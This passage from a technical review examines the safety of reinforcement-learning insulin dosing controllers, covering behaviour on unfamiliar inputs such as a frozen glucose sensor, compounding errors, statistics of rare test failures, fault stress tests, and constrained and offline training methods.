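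Developers can add a signal that an input is unfamiliar, such as disagreement between several networks, which a single policy network can't provide. Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, used five networks to forecast glucose, each with different random internal connections. The forecasts tend to differ where there are no training data, and the planner counted that disagreement as a risk. This helped early in training but made little difference later, when the forecasts had improved.

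### When networks fall back on an average

There is good evidence that neural networks tend to behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs usually moved towards one constant value, close to the best single answer the network could give if it ignored its input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, that is the average of the training answers.

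The proposed explanation is that training aligns a network's weights with patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those weights less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input, which together come close to the best single answer to give for every input.

This tendency can produce caution if developers choose the training task with it in mind. In one experiment, a network earned 1 point for labelling a picture correctly, lost 4 for a wrong label and got 0 for declining. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same one earns −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. A network trained to predict the points for each option declined more often as Kang and colleagues added more noise to the pictures. A network trained in the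 usual way to name the object almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

For insulin, the constant answer could be dangerous. A person who uses 40 units a day, half of it as basal insulin, averages about 1.7 units an hour, twice the basal rate of 0.83. If a policy defaults to that average overnight, it delivers 2.5 unneeded units in three hours, enough to eventually lower glucose by 125 mg/dL. During a large meal, the same rate would be far too low. A constant near the basal rate would be much safer for someone who isn't eating, but still wrong for someone whose glucose is already low or who has a lot of insulin on board.

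It is also uncertain whether an insulin policy would behave this way. The images in these tests have hundreds or thousands of input values, while Fox and colleagues' policy takes 96. Rocha and colleagues think that networks with few inputs and no limit on their output tend to diverge, while those with many inputs or built-in normalisation tend towards a constant. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible answer attracts less suspicion. Kang and colleagues tested networks that learned from correct answers, and left problems with a sequence of decisions to future research. A policy trained by trial and error has no correct doses to average. The nearest equivalent to that average is the fixed dose that would earn the most reward, and nobody has shown that such policies drift towards it.

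Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adding scattered bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces raised a network's age estimates, moving them away from the constant. They suspect that the network had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. An insulin controller could respond similarly to a row of glucose readings stuck at 300 mg/dL, which is unfamiliar as a whole but strongly resembles the high readings that called for insulin in training.

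Designers can choose the default more deliberately, but it has to be a safe dose as well as a predictable one. *XQCfD* (2026) uses a network design whose output, far from the data, spreads evenly over all possible actions, which helps a robot explore. If an insulin policy chose its doses that way, with a maximum dose of 8 units and half of the action range meaning no insulin, it would deliver an average of 2 units every five minutes, or 24 an hour.

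### How one wrong dose leads to the next

Because a policy's doses change its later readings, a small error can grow. Suppose each decision adds an error of 1 mg/dL to the patient's glucose, and the body and policy together multiply the existing error by a fixed factor every five minutes. If the factor is 0.9, the total error levels off at 10 mg/dL. If it is 1.1, the total passes 100 mg/dL in a little over two hours. The factor depends partly on how the policy responds, so a policy can make small errors grow even if the body alone would reduce them.

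*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines compounding error by comparing how far a policy's actions differ from an expert's on the recorded data with how far the system strays when the policy runs by itself. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the gap between the two can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even for some systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. Their result concerns policies that learn only from an expert's records and choose actions from a continuous range, as a dosing policy does.

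The proof uses two systems that need different responses but look alike in the expert's data. A policy that copies the expert closely enough to score well will destabilise at least one of them. In a simulation of such a system, giving no input did better in the long run than any of the learned policies. In type 1 diabetes, insulin can be withheld only temporarily, because glucose climbs without it.

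This is a worst case, and imitation does not always lead to it. The University of Virginia's neural network, for example, performed about as well as the MPC controller it copied. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid it. Errors stay limited if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations, and in their simulations it helped to have the policy commit to several actions at a time. A policy trained by trial and error has an advantage over one that only imitates, because its training includes the consequences of its own small mistakes.

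That protection weakens when the patient reacts in a way the simulator didn't model, such as eating in response to low glucose. Suppose a policy gives too much insulin, and the person eats 20 grams of carbohydrate to treat the resulting low. Glucose then rises quickly, which in training nearly always meant an ordinary meal. The policy may therefore give insulin for a meal, perhaps 6 units for 60 grams, when the right dose is zero. The second low would be deeper than the first, and the readings would be even less like those in training.

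The delay in insulin's effect makes this worse. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) explains that drugs with delayed and prolonged effects break this assumption, because what happens next also depends on earlier doses. Two people may both have a glucose of 120 mg/dL, one with no insulin on board beyond the basal supply and the other with 4 units still to act. The second person is heading for severe hypoglycaemia unless they eat. Kang calls a state "irrecoverable" if it is safe in itself but leads to an unsafe one whatever the controller does next, and the second person is in such a state if the controller can act only through an insulin pump.

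A four-hour record of doses, like the one Fox and colleagues' policy receives, supplies most of the missing information, but the policy still has to learn how to use it. Kwon and colleagues scored each action in training by the glucose forecast for the next two hours, because accumulated insulin does not show in the immediate reading. Yamagata and colleagues' planner chose doses using a four-hour forecast, but even that was sometimes too short. After some evening meals the planner gave too much insulin, and glucose fell dangerously in the early morning, after the forecast had ended. For one virtual adolescent, glucose reached an extreme level on all 30 test days. The meals came from the same schedule as in training, so doses can accumulate to a dangerous total even on familiar inputs.

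### The frozen sensor in numbers

A frozen sensor causes a wrong dose and also removes the readings that would reveal the error. Suppose the sensor sticks at 300 mg/dL after a meal, and true glucose then falls to the target of 120. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the policy gives (300 − 120)/50 = 3.6 units. The right correction is zero, and even one unit would lower glucose to 70, the threshold for hypoglycaemia.

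By the same arithmetic, 3.6 units would take glucose from 120 to −60 mg/dL. Glucose can't fall below zero, but the negative result still means that the dose could kill. A fixed correction factor is a fair approximation in the ordinary range but fails at extreme lows, where each further unit has less glucose left to remove.

The dose of 3.6 units is what *f*1 gives at a reading of 300. The same rule responded safely when the software recorded a lost signal as 0. A reading of 300 is well within the training range, so the rule is not extrapolating, and the dose would be correct if the reading were true.

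With a working sensor, the reading would start to fall within the hour and the policy would stop dosing. This happens even if the sensor always reads 30 mg/dL too high. The displayed value then settles at 120 and the true value at 90, which is lower than intended but not dangerous. If the sensor is frozen, insulin doesn't change the reading, so a rule that ignores insulin on board repeats the 3.6-unit dose every five minutes, for a total of 43.2 units within an hour.

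Subtracting the insulin on board prevents this rapid stacking, but the person still gets too much insulin. The rule first gives 3.6 units. While the reading stays at 300, it then replaces that insulin as it is used up, to keep 3.6 units on board. If a quarter of the insulin on board is used up each hour, the rule adds about 0.9 units an hour, and after four hours it has delivered 7.2 units to someone who needed none.

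A learned policy has no explicit formula for insulin on board, so it may do better or worse than this rule. Its response depends on what usually caused readings to stay high despite insulin during training. For a policy that has to infer meals from the glucose curve, the usual cause was a large meal still being absorbed, and giving more insulin earned the most reward.

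## What good test results show about rare failures

A policy that would respond to a frozen sensor with repeated overdoses can still pass every test in which the sensor works. A clean test record is therefore evidence mainly about the tested conditions, and even under those conditions it can miss rare failures. The study by Fox and colleagues shows both limits well because they tested their policies for much longer than usual and published the failures. They trained three policies for each of 30 virtual patients and ran each of these 90 policies for 100 separate ten-day periods, for a total of 9,000 runs, or about 246 years of simulated life.

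### What counted as a failure

Fox and colleagues called a run a "catastrophic failure" if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, a level from which they considered recovery highly unlikely. The failure rate is not a death rate, because the virtual patients never eat to treat low glucose, as a real patient could. But the failure rate also leaves out runs in which glucose fell to 20 mg/dL and recovered, although a real person could have lost consciousness.

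The definition of failure also excludes harm from too little insulin. For one virtual adolescent, the policies trained from scratch learned to give no insulin. Even without insulin, this patient's glucose stayed below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days, so the training penalty for extreme glucose never applied. The patient's glucose was above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time, but this did not count as a failure.

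Other studies define failure differently. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave its virtual patients a rescue meal when glucose fell below 30 mg/dL. A run that would have failed in Fox and colleagues' tests could therefore continue, so the two studies' failure rates are not comparable.

### Choosing which version to test

Training does not improve a policy steadily. After each round, Fox and colleagues ran the current version on ten days of validation data, simulated days that they used only to choose between versions. Performance generally rose over time but sometimes dropped sharply. The failure rate in the final test depended heavily on how they chose the version:

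| Version chosen | Test runs that failed |
|---|---|
| The one from the final round | Almost half |
| The one with the lowest average risk in validation | Nearly a fifth |
| The one with the lowest average risk, after excluding versions that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation | 0.07% |

All three cases used the same training method. A ten-day average can stay low despite one brief, dangerous drop in blood glucose, whereas the 30 mg/dL rule excludes a version after a single such drop.

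More training on a patient's own data did not always make a policy safer. Fox and colleagues also took policies trained on one patient and trained them further on another in the same age group. The policies had no failures before this further training. Their failure rate rose to 0.5% after five rounds and ended at 0.22%, possibly because they had learned to dose more aggressively.

Excluding failed cases can also make a method look better than it is. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* used a cohort of 68 virtual patients and discarded one because training never reached an acceptable policy. The paper discloses this, but its results describe only patients for whom training worked.

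### Twelve years without a failure

The transferred policies failed in 20 of 9,000 runs. Fox and colleagues found no failures when they counted only the first five test runs for each policy, although these 450 runs covered more than 12 simulated years.

That result is unsurprising. At a rate of 20 in 9,000, the expected number of failures in 450 runs is exactly one. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

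(1 − *p*)^*n*

which here is about 37%. A team that stopped after 12 clean years would have had better than a one-in-three chance of missing the problem entirely.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Setting the chance of no failures to 5% and solving for *p* gives a limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 450 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.67%, three times the rate found in the full test. In use, even the lower rate of one failure in 450 ten-day runs would mean one failure every 12 years per patient, or about 81 a year among 1,000 users if nobody intervened.

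Other results with no failures also need to be checked against the number of runs. When Fox and colleagues kept only the best of the three policies for each patient, the failure rate for training from scratch fell from 0.07% to zero. At the old rate, their 3,000 runs would produce two failures on average, and none about 14% of the time. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* also reports no failures and describes this as slightly better than Fox and colleagues' result, while acknowledging that it used 20 runs per patient instead of 100. With 30 patients, that would be 600 runs, and a policy with a 0.07% failure rate would pass all of them two times in three. The study's better evidence is that glucose stayed above 50 mg/dL in every run, which leaves some margin before a lethal low.

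Failure rates are easier to compare per patient-day than per run when runs differ in length. Fox and colleagues saw only 5 failures in three-day runs, a rate of about 0.05%, and concluded that longer runs fail more often. Most of that difference arises because shorter runs leave less time for a failure. Assuming 9,000 runs again, 5 failures in 27,000 days is one every 5,400 days, compared with one every 4,500 days in the ten-day runs.

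### When failures cluster in a few patients

The limit of 0.67% assumes that the 450 runs are independent samples of everyone who might use the controller, but they came from 30 patients, with 15 runs each. Failures were also spread unevenly across patients, and one virtual adult had the highest failure rate in experiment after experiment. In a test on seven hard-to-control patients, repeating the same random meals and sensor noise throughout training raised the failure rate from 0.15% to 2.05%, largely because of this adult.

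Suppose that one person in 20 has a physiology that makes the policy fail in 20% of runs, and that the policy never fails for anyone else. The average failure rate is 1%, above the supposed limit. If each of the 450 runs used a different person, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1%. With 15 runs on each of 30 people, the chance is about 23%, mainly because many groups of 30 include no vulnerable people.

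More runs on the same 30 patients would measure their failure rate more precisely but would reveal little about other patients. Even if none of the 30 is vulnerable, up to about 10% of people could be, by the rule of three. For a single patient, 15 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 18%. Testing one policy also reveals little about others, because one round of training may produce a policy that is dangerous for a patient and the next may produce one that is safe for the same patient.

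### How the conventional controller compared

The learned policies compare well with conventional control. Policies trained from scratch failed in 0.07% of runs, PID control without meal announcements in 0.12%, transferred policies in 0.22%, and the hand-dosing rule in 0.26%. With meal announcements, neither PID nor the learned policy failed in any run. By the rule of three, this puts both failure rates below about 0.03%, ignoring any clustering among runs.

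The percentages correspond to about 6 failures for the policies trained from scratch and 11 for PID. If both had the same true failure rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. The data therefore support the claim that the learned policies were roughly as safe as PID in these tests, but not that they were safer. It would still be unfair to reject a learned controller for failing occasionally when PID, the established alternative, also fails.

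A PID controller is easier to analyse outside the test conditions than a neural network is. One of its terms adds up the gap between glucose and its target at every past step. If the sensor freezes at 300 mg/dL and the target is 120, that sum grows by 180 every five minutes, so the dose keeps rising. An engineer can see this fault in the formula and limit the sum before any patient uses the controller.

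### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Random testing becomes very slow when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε runs. Showing it with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε runs, so showing that fewer than one ten-day run in a million fails would take about 82,000 simulated years.

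Researchers found failures more efficiently than random testing by learning from earlier versions of a policy, which fail more often. They trained a second network on records from those versions to predict which starting positions lead to failure, then tested the final policy in the positions where the network predicted failure was most likely. For a simulated humanoid trained to stand, random testing typically needed 110,000 runs to find one fall, while the guided search needed 33. The approach works only if the final policy's failures are related to those of earlier versions.

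O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, applied a similar idea to insulin. They simulated an evening meal followed by a night without food, and gradually shifted the sampling towards cases that produced low glucose (hypoglycaemia). To keep the estimated probability correct, they weighted each case by how common it was under the original assumptions. They found 2 to 10 times as many episodes of hypoglycaemia as random sampling did with the same number of simulations. The search concentrated on one danger, overeating at the evening meal.

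Both methods search more thoroughly for failures, but only within a distribution that someone has already specified. O'Kelly and colleagues mention a patient who ran a marathon the day before as an example of how hard it is to specify all the conditions a controller will meet. If the assumed distribution gives a frozen sensor a probability of zero, reweighting will never produce one.

### Why familiar tests set no limit for unfamiliar inputs

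Let *q* be the share of ten-day periods that contain something the tests left out, such as a frozen sensor. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − *q*) × *p*(familiar) + *q* × *p*(unfamiliar)

Fox and colleagues' tests estimate only *p*(familiar), because they used the same patients and the same rules for generating meals and sensor noise as training. Suppose *p*(familiar) is 0.07% and *q* is 1%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.07% to 1.07%, depending on the rate on unfamiliar inputs, which the tests didn't measure. Another million runs of the same kind would not narrow that range. Failures do become more common with at least one kind of change, since Kwon and colleagues found that policies that met their safety limits in training often broke them on unseen patients.

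In *GUIDE*, Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained policies that advise people when to take insulin or eat, and the best one kept glucose in range 85.49% of the time across models of 25 people. They trained and tested each policy in the same simulation, where a neural network predicts the person's glucose, three main meals come at ordinary hours and the person follows every recommendation. The result shows that the policy learned its task, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would perform when the person ignores the advice or the glucose predictor is wrong.

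### Tests with faults and missed meals

Stress tests address *p*(unfamiliar) by deliberately introducing problems. Developers of conventional controllers already do this before human trials. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) based nine scenarios on the tests that regulators see, including one in which the basal supply was set 25% too low throughout. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou and Ren (2022) built a simulator that injects faults based on FDA recalls and adverse-event reports, and tried it on two conventional controllers.

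For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence is thinner and mixed. In *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose*, randomly skipping 10% of meal boluses reduced time in range by only about 3% for one of the trained policies. According to Khamesian and colleagues, an earlier study found that policies trained on fixed records were robust to irregular meals and sensor errors. These results suggest that not every departure from training is disastrous, but a good average can include a few dangerous runs.

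*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that an ordinary mismatch in timing did much more damage. Hospital staff measure glucose and adjust insulin at irregular times, but researchers usually group the records into fixed blocks before training. Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL at 1 pm and 250 at 2:30, and a nurse raises the insulin five minutes later. With two-hour blocks starting at noon, a common method pairs the increase with the reading from the previous block, so the policy learns from an example of someone raising insulin at 110. In real intensive-care records, grouping reversed cause and effect like this in over 70% of the cases where a reading prompted an adjustment.

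Frost and colleagues trained policies on original and grouped versions of the same simulated records, then ran them on virtual patients with irregular decision times. Policies trained on records grouped into four-hour blocks scored up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records, and worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. When the team instead estimated performance from the records, the estimates were reasonably accurate for the original records but 1.5 to 3 times too favourable for the grouped ones. The grouped test data contained the same distortion as the training data, so the test could not reveal it. Of 50 healthcare studies the team reviewed, 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records.

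The most detailed recent fault test of a learned insulin controller comes from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*. Their controller isn't an unconstrained policy: it plans doses using a learned model of glucose, and fixed limits apply to each dose. They tested it on ten virtual patients and reported time below 70 mg/dL both on average and for the worst-affected fifth:

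| Condition | In range, average | Below 70, average | Below 70, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Extra sensor noise | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| 5% of readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Each dose one step late | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
| Unannounced 90 g meal | 63.8% | 6.9% | 20.6% |

With extra sensor noise, average time in range did not change, but the worst-affected fifth spent over seven hours a day below 70 mg/dL. The figures imply that the other four-fifths averaged only about 0.9% of their time below that level, less than without the fault. A developer who looked only at average time in range would have concluded that the noise was harmless. The harm occurred even though the planner accounted for noise and missing readings when choosing doses.

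Zhang and colleagues also tested policies trained directly by three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, under the same dose limits. One of these policies left patients' glucose below 70 mg/dL for 34.7% of the time, so the results are weak evidence of how a well-trained policy responds to faults. The test also used short random gaps in sensor readings, not a sensor that freezes for hours.

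Harder tests now exist, such as the benchmark in *DiabAgent*, which has 212 simulated three-day tasks. In one task design, missed meals and exercise cause low glucose while the sensor reads too high. *DiabAgent* reports results for language-model agents and rule-based controllers, but not for any reinforcement-learning policy. The scoring would also need to change before the benchmark could measure rare overdoses. The hypoglycaemia part of the score reaches zero once glucose has been below 70 mg/dL for 15% of the time, or about 11 hours in three days, so a mild low of that length gets the same score as a fatal one.

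## Safety penalties and constraints applied during training

Developers can try to prevent harmful doses before any testing by making safety part of what the policy learns. For example, they can attach a large penalty to dangerous outcomes or limit how much danger the policy causes on average. These penalties and limits shape the network's weights during training. The pump then runs the finished network, and nothing in the network checks whether the next dose meets the safety requirement used in training.

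### Putting a price on a lethal run

The simplest example is the penalty of 100,000 points that Fox and colleagues attached to lethal glucose levels so that a policy would not gain by ending a run early. Suppose an unskilled policy leaves glucose at 400 mg/dL, where the risk index is about 56. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the policy loses about 5,600 points by staying there indefinitely. It loses only about 1,000 by bringing glucose down from 400 to 10 mg/dL in even steps over two hours, which ends the run. The policy would therefore score better by killing the patient if there were no penalty. The penalty raises the loss from the fall to nearly 80,000 points, even after discounting.

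In a test on six virtual patients, some ordinary and some hard to control, the penalty cut the share of runs with a catastrophic failure from 4.2% to 0.2%. The penalty mattered most for policies trained from scratch. For a competent policy with an average risk of 6.5, the expected loss over the whole future is only about 650 points, roughly the same as the loss from taking glucose from 140 down to 10 mg/dL.

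When Fox and colleagues moved an already competent policy to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward instead. Any glucose level between about 36 and 570 mg/dL then earned a positive reward, so a longer run usually scored better. Dropping the penalty also made the scores more consistent from run to run, which gave the training algorithm a steadier signal.

A very large penalty can distort learning. For one virtual adolescent, the penalty was so much larger than ordinary rewards that the network quickly learned to give no insulin and stopped trying alternatives. Starting from another patient's policy avoided the problem, and the adolescent's time with blood glucose above 180 mg/dL fell from 97% to 39%.

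A policy trained with a penalty will also still risk harm if the benefit is large enough. If each lethal run loses 100,000 points, a policy that maximises its expected score would accept a 0.1% chance of killing the patient in return for slightly more than 100 points of better control. Developers can increase the penalty, but it is hard to know in advance how large it must be to keep the danger acceptable. It is more direct to specify the acceptable level of danger and have the training algorithm adjust the penalty to meet it.

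### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is the standard way to do this. It scores each step twice, with a reward *R* for good control and a separate cost *C* for danger. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise *E*[Σ γ^*t* *R*(*s*, *a*)] subject to *E*[Σ γ^*t* *C*(*s*, *a*)] ≤ *d*

Here *s* is the patient's condition at step *t*, *a* is the dose, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count slightly less. *E* is the average over the runs the policy produces in training, and *d* is the limit the developers choose.

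The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Write *J*R for the expected total reward and *J*C for the expected total cost. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

*J*R − λ(*J*C − *d*)

where λ is a price on danger that changes during training. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adds η(*J*C − *d*) to λ, where η is a step size, and resets λ to zero if it would become negative. With a limit of 100 and η = 0.035, the values Kwon and colleagues used, an average cost of 140 raises the price by 1.4. If the cost later drops to 80, the price falls by 0.7. Training ideally ends with a policy that meets the limit, and the developers then discard λ.

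Such a limit applies to an average, so a controller can meet it and still cause serious harm on a single day. In Kwon and colleagues' cost formula, the cost rises steadily as glucose falls below 70 mg/dL and much faster below 54. Ignoring small terms for how fast glucose is changing, five minutes at 20 mg/dL adds about 12.7. Half an hour at that level, where a person could lose consciousness, adds about 76, which is within the limit of 100 for a one-day run. Averaging over several days allows even more harm on one of them. If the total is 20 on each of nine days and 800 on the tenth, the average is 98, although the tenth day could include five hours at 20 mg/dL.

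A limit *d* on the average daily cost also restricts how often very bad days occur. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability of a day's cost reaching *k* is at most *d*/*k*. If a lethal day has a cost of 10,000, an average limit of 100 allows at most one lethal day in 100. Reducing this to one in a million with the same limit would require a cost of 100 million for a lethal day, and training would rarely include a day with that cost for the algorithm to learn from.

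The average also covers only the patients in training. If someone more sensitive to insulin later uses the policy, a dose that was harmless in training may cause dangerously low blood sugar. *J*C doesn't include that event, so the policy still counts as within its limit no matter how many such people use it.

### One training patient and nine new ones

Kwon and colleagues simulated children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without one. For each of these nine groups, they used eight constrained algorithms to train policies on one virtual patient, then tested the policies on the group's nine other patients without further training.

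These policies recommend both boluses and meals, while the basal supply stays fixed. They receive 14 numbers at each step, including the latest glucose reading, the bolus insulin on board, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Training lasted 5 million five-minute steps, or about 47 simulated years, split into one-day runs. The tests lasted seven days, and the researchers repeated everything with three random seeds.

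The algorithms enforce the limit in different ways. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO use a Lagrangian price. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) makes small updates and estimates before each one whether the new policy would still meet the limit. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. PCPO and CUP first improve the reward and then move the policy back to the nearest one that meets the limit. FOCOPS uses a simpler calculation for a similar purpose. The averages across all nine groups were:

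| Algorithm | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
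| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

For CPO, the difference is about two and a half hours a day outside the target range. Kwon and colleagues give two examples of safety requirements, over 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both on the training patient, but none of them met either on the new patients. PCPO controlled glucose badly even on the training patient, so its results reflect failed training and are weak evidence about the effect of switching to new patients.

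The longer tests do not explain the difference, because the figures for the training patient also come from seven-day runs. A better score on the training patient also did not reliably predict a better score on new patients. FOCOPS was 5.3 percentage points ahead of TRPO-Lag on the training patient but only 1 point ahead on the new ones, a gap within the variation between seeds.

### Other explanations for the gap

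The new patients could simply be harder to control. Kwon and colleagues did not rule this out by training a policy on each new patient and testing it on that same patient. Their training patients do not seem to have been unusually easy, however. Kwon and colleagues adapted their virtual patients from the open-source set that Fox and colleagues used, and trained on the first child, adolescent and adult in it. Fox and colleagues had put that child and that adult among the seven patients they found hardest to control. The comparison is rough because Kwon and colleagues changed the physiology, for example by doubling the speed at which patients with type 1 diabetes absorb carbohydrate.

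Fox and colleagues' transfer experiment comes closer to the missing comparison. Policies trained from scratch on each patient had a median risk of 6.50. For policies first trained on a different patient of the same age group, the median started at 10.31, fell to 7.95 after about half a year of data from the new patient, and ended at 6.83. The test patients were the same throughout, so their difficulty cannot explain the improvement. These policies learned under a penalty or an adjusted reward rather than a cost limit, but the result makes it likely that much of the gap Kwon and colleagues found is a real failure to carry over to new patients.

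The simulator also blocks some doses itself. It rejects any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, within an hour of the previous bolus, or after eight boluses in a day. The virtual patient also accepts a recommended meal whenever the reading is below 70, even when the usual rules would block it. These rules apply equally to training and new patients, so they do not explain the gap. They probably make the policies look safer than they are. For example, if a policy requested a second large bolus five minutes after the first, the simulator would discard it. A policy trained this way may depend on the rules, because training never includes the effects of the blocked doses.

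A fall in time in range is also far from catastrophic. Even on the new patients, seven algorithms kept glucose in range more than 74% of the time, above the usual clinical target of 70%. Kwon and colleagues did not report how many runs reached a lethal glucose level. For new patients with type 1 diabetes, they reported rates under CPO of 12.4% for low-glucose events and 0.3% for high-glucose events, so the errors were mainly lows, the more dangerous kind. They did not report these rates separately for the training patients, so it is unclear whether lows were more common in the new patients.

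They also reported clinical measures rather than the cost that the algorithms had limited, so the results do not directly show how far that cost exceeded 100 on new patients. The benchmark is good evidence that safe control of one patient does not fully carry over to others, though it provides little evidence of how often a constrained policy gives a life-threatening dose. It does not test new kinds of sensor fault, because only the patients' bodies changed.

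### Keeping doses close to the records

Some methods avoid trial and error and learn from records of past treatment, keeping the policy's doses close to recorded ones. This deals with the problem of a critic that overrates doses nobody tried. An early test for insulin, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, compared three such methods on 30 virtual patients. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses a second network to generate doses like those in the records, and the policy chooses among them with small adjustments. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's estimates for doses outside the records. The third method, TD3-BC, trains the policy to maximise

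*wQ*(*h*, *u*) − (*u* − *a*)²

where *Q* is the critic's estimate, *h* the history, *u* the policy's dose, *a* the recorded dose and *w* a weight. Suppose the record shows 2 units and the critic wrongly prefers 8. The second term subtracts 36 for a dose of 8 units but only 0.36 for one of 2.6 units, so the critic would have to overrate 8 units enormously for the policy to choose it.

The researchers generated 208 days of records for each patient with a PID controller whose doses they varied at random. A formula set the mealtime boluses, and the learned policies controlled only the basal supply. The results were:

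| Controller | In range | Below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% |

TD3-BC performed better than the controller that supplied its training data, and it did not cause more lows. Glucose stayed between 10 and 1,000 mg/dL in every run of the three learned methods. Each method had 270 runs, nine per patient, so by the rule of three the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of leaving that range is about 1.1%.

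Staying close to the recorded doses is safe only if those doses were good. When the researchers collected the data with a poorly tuned PID controller, time in range under TD3-BC fell by 13.2 percentage points and time below 70 mg/dL rose by 8.1 points. The policy still performed better than the controller it had learned from, but it had much of the same weakness.

The researchers replaced each missing reading with the target glucose value so that the PID controller would not give a large dose without data. The learned policy could not distinguish these filled gaps from real readings at target, and its time in range fell by 7.3 points. It outperformed PID in the tests with falsely low readings and exaggerated meal announcements. The paper still concludes that the policy's action in a given situation cannot be guaranteed, and it recommends separate safeguards to identify harmful doses.

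### Keeping the patient close to the records too

A sequence of doses can lead to a condition that no recorded patient was in, even if each dose resembles a recorded one. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore restrict the patient's condition and the treatment together in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. Their system, OGSRL, was built for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

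OGSRL first draws a tight boundary, called a guardian, around the combinations of patient condition and treatment that occur in the records. It adds a penalty whenever the policy leads outside this boundary. It also learns a model that predicts how patients respond. A constrained algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to limits on the boundary penalty, low blood oxygen and low urine output.

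Yan and colleagues used records of 18,923 intensive care stays. The clinicians' treatment earned an average reward of 73.5. A policy trained with the oxygen and urine limits but without the boundary earned 7.7, while one trained with both earned 111. This suggests that such limits are of little use when the policy can move into conditions where the predictive model is unreliable. The full system's estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for clinicians.

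These policies were never used to treat patients, and the outcomes are estimates from past data. The researchers also grouped that data into four-hour blocks, which Frost and colleagues found can reverse cause and effect and make such estimates too favourable. The mortality figure is therefore weak evidence of a benefit.

The system's guarantee is that, with enough data, the policy stays inside the recorded region for *H* steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ − β. Here δ is the chance that the records gave a misleading boundary, and β is the chance the developers accept of the policy leaving the region. The proof covers a boundary made from polynomials, but the experiments used a simpler approximation. The proof also assumes that future patients will respond like the recorded ones.

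A similar guarantee for insulin would not cover a frozen sensor, because the boundary of the recorded region can only be as accurate as the measurements. A reading of 300 mg/dL after a meal, followed by a correction dose, lies well inside that region even if the patient's true glucose is 120.

Yan and colleagues contrast their approach with shielding, which checks each action during use, and say real-time correction is infeasible in medical treatment. That is reasonable for systems that advise hospital doctors, who make the final decision themselves. But software in an insulin pump already handles every dose before delivery and could check it then.

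### A statistical test before a policy is released

Another weakness of cost limits is that the measured average may look safe by luck. A Seldonian algorithm addresses this by having the developer state a safety requirement and the largest acceptable probability of returning a policy that breaks it. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. If the test does not give enough confidence that the policy meets the requirement, the algorithm returns no policy.

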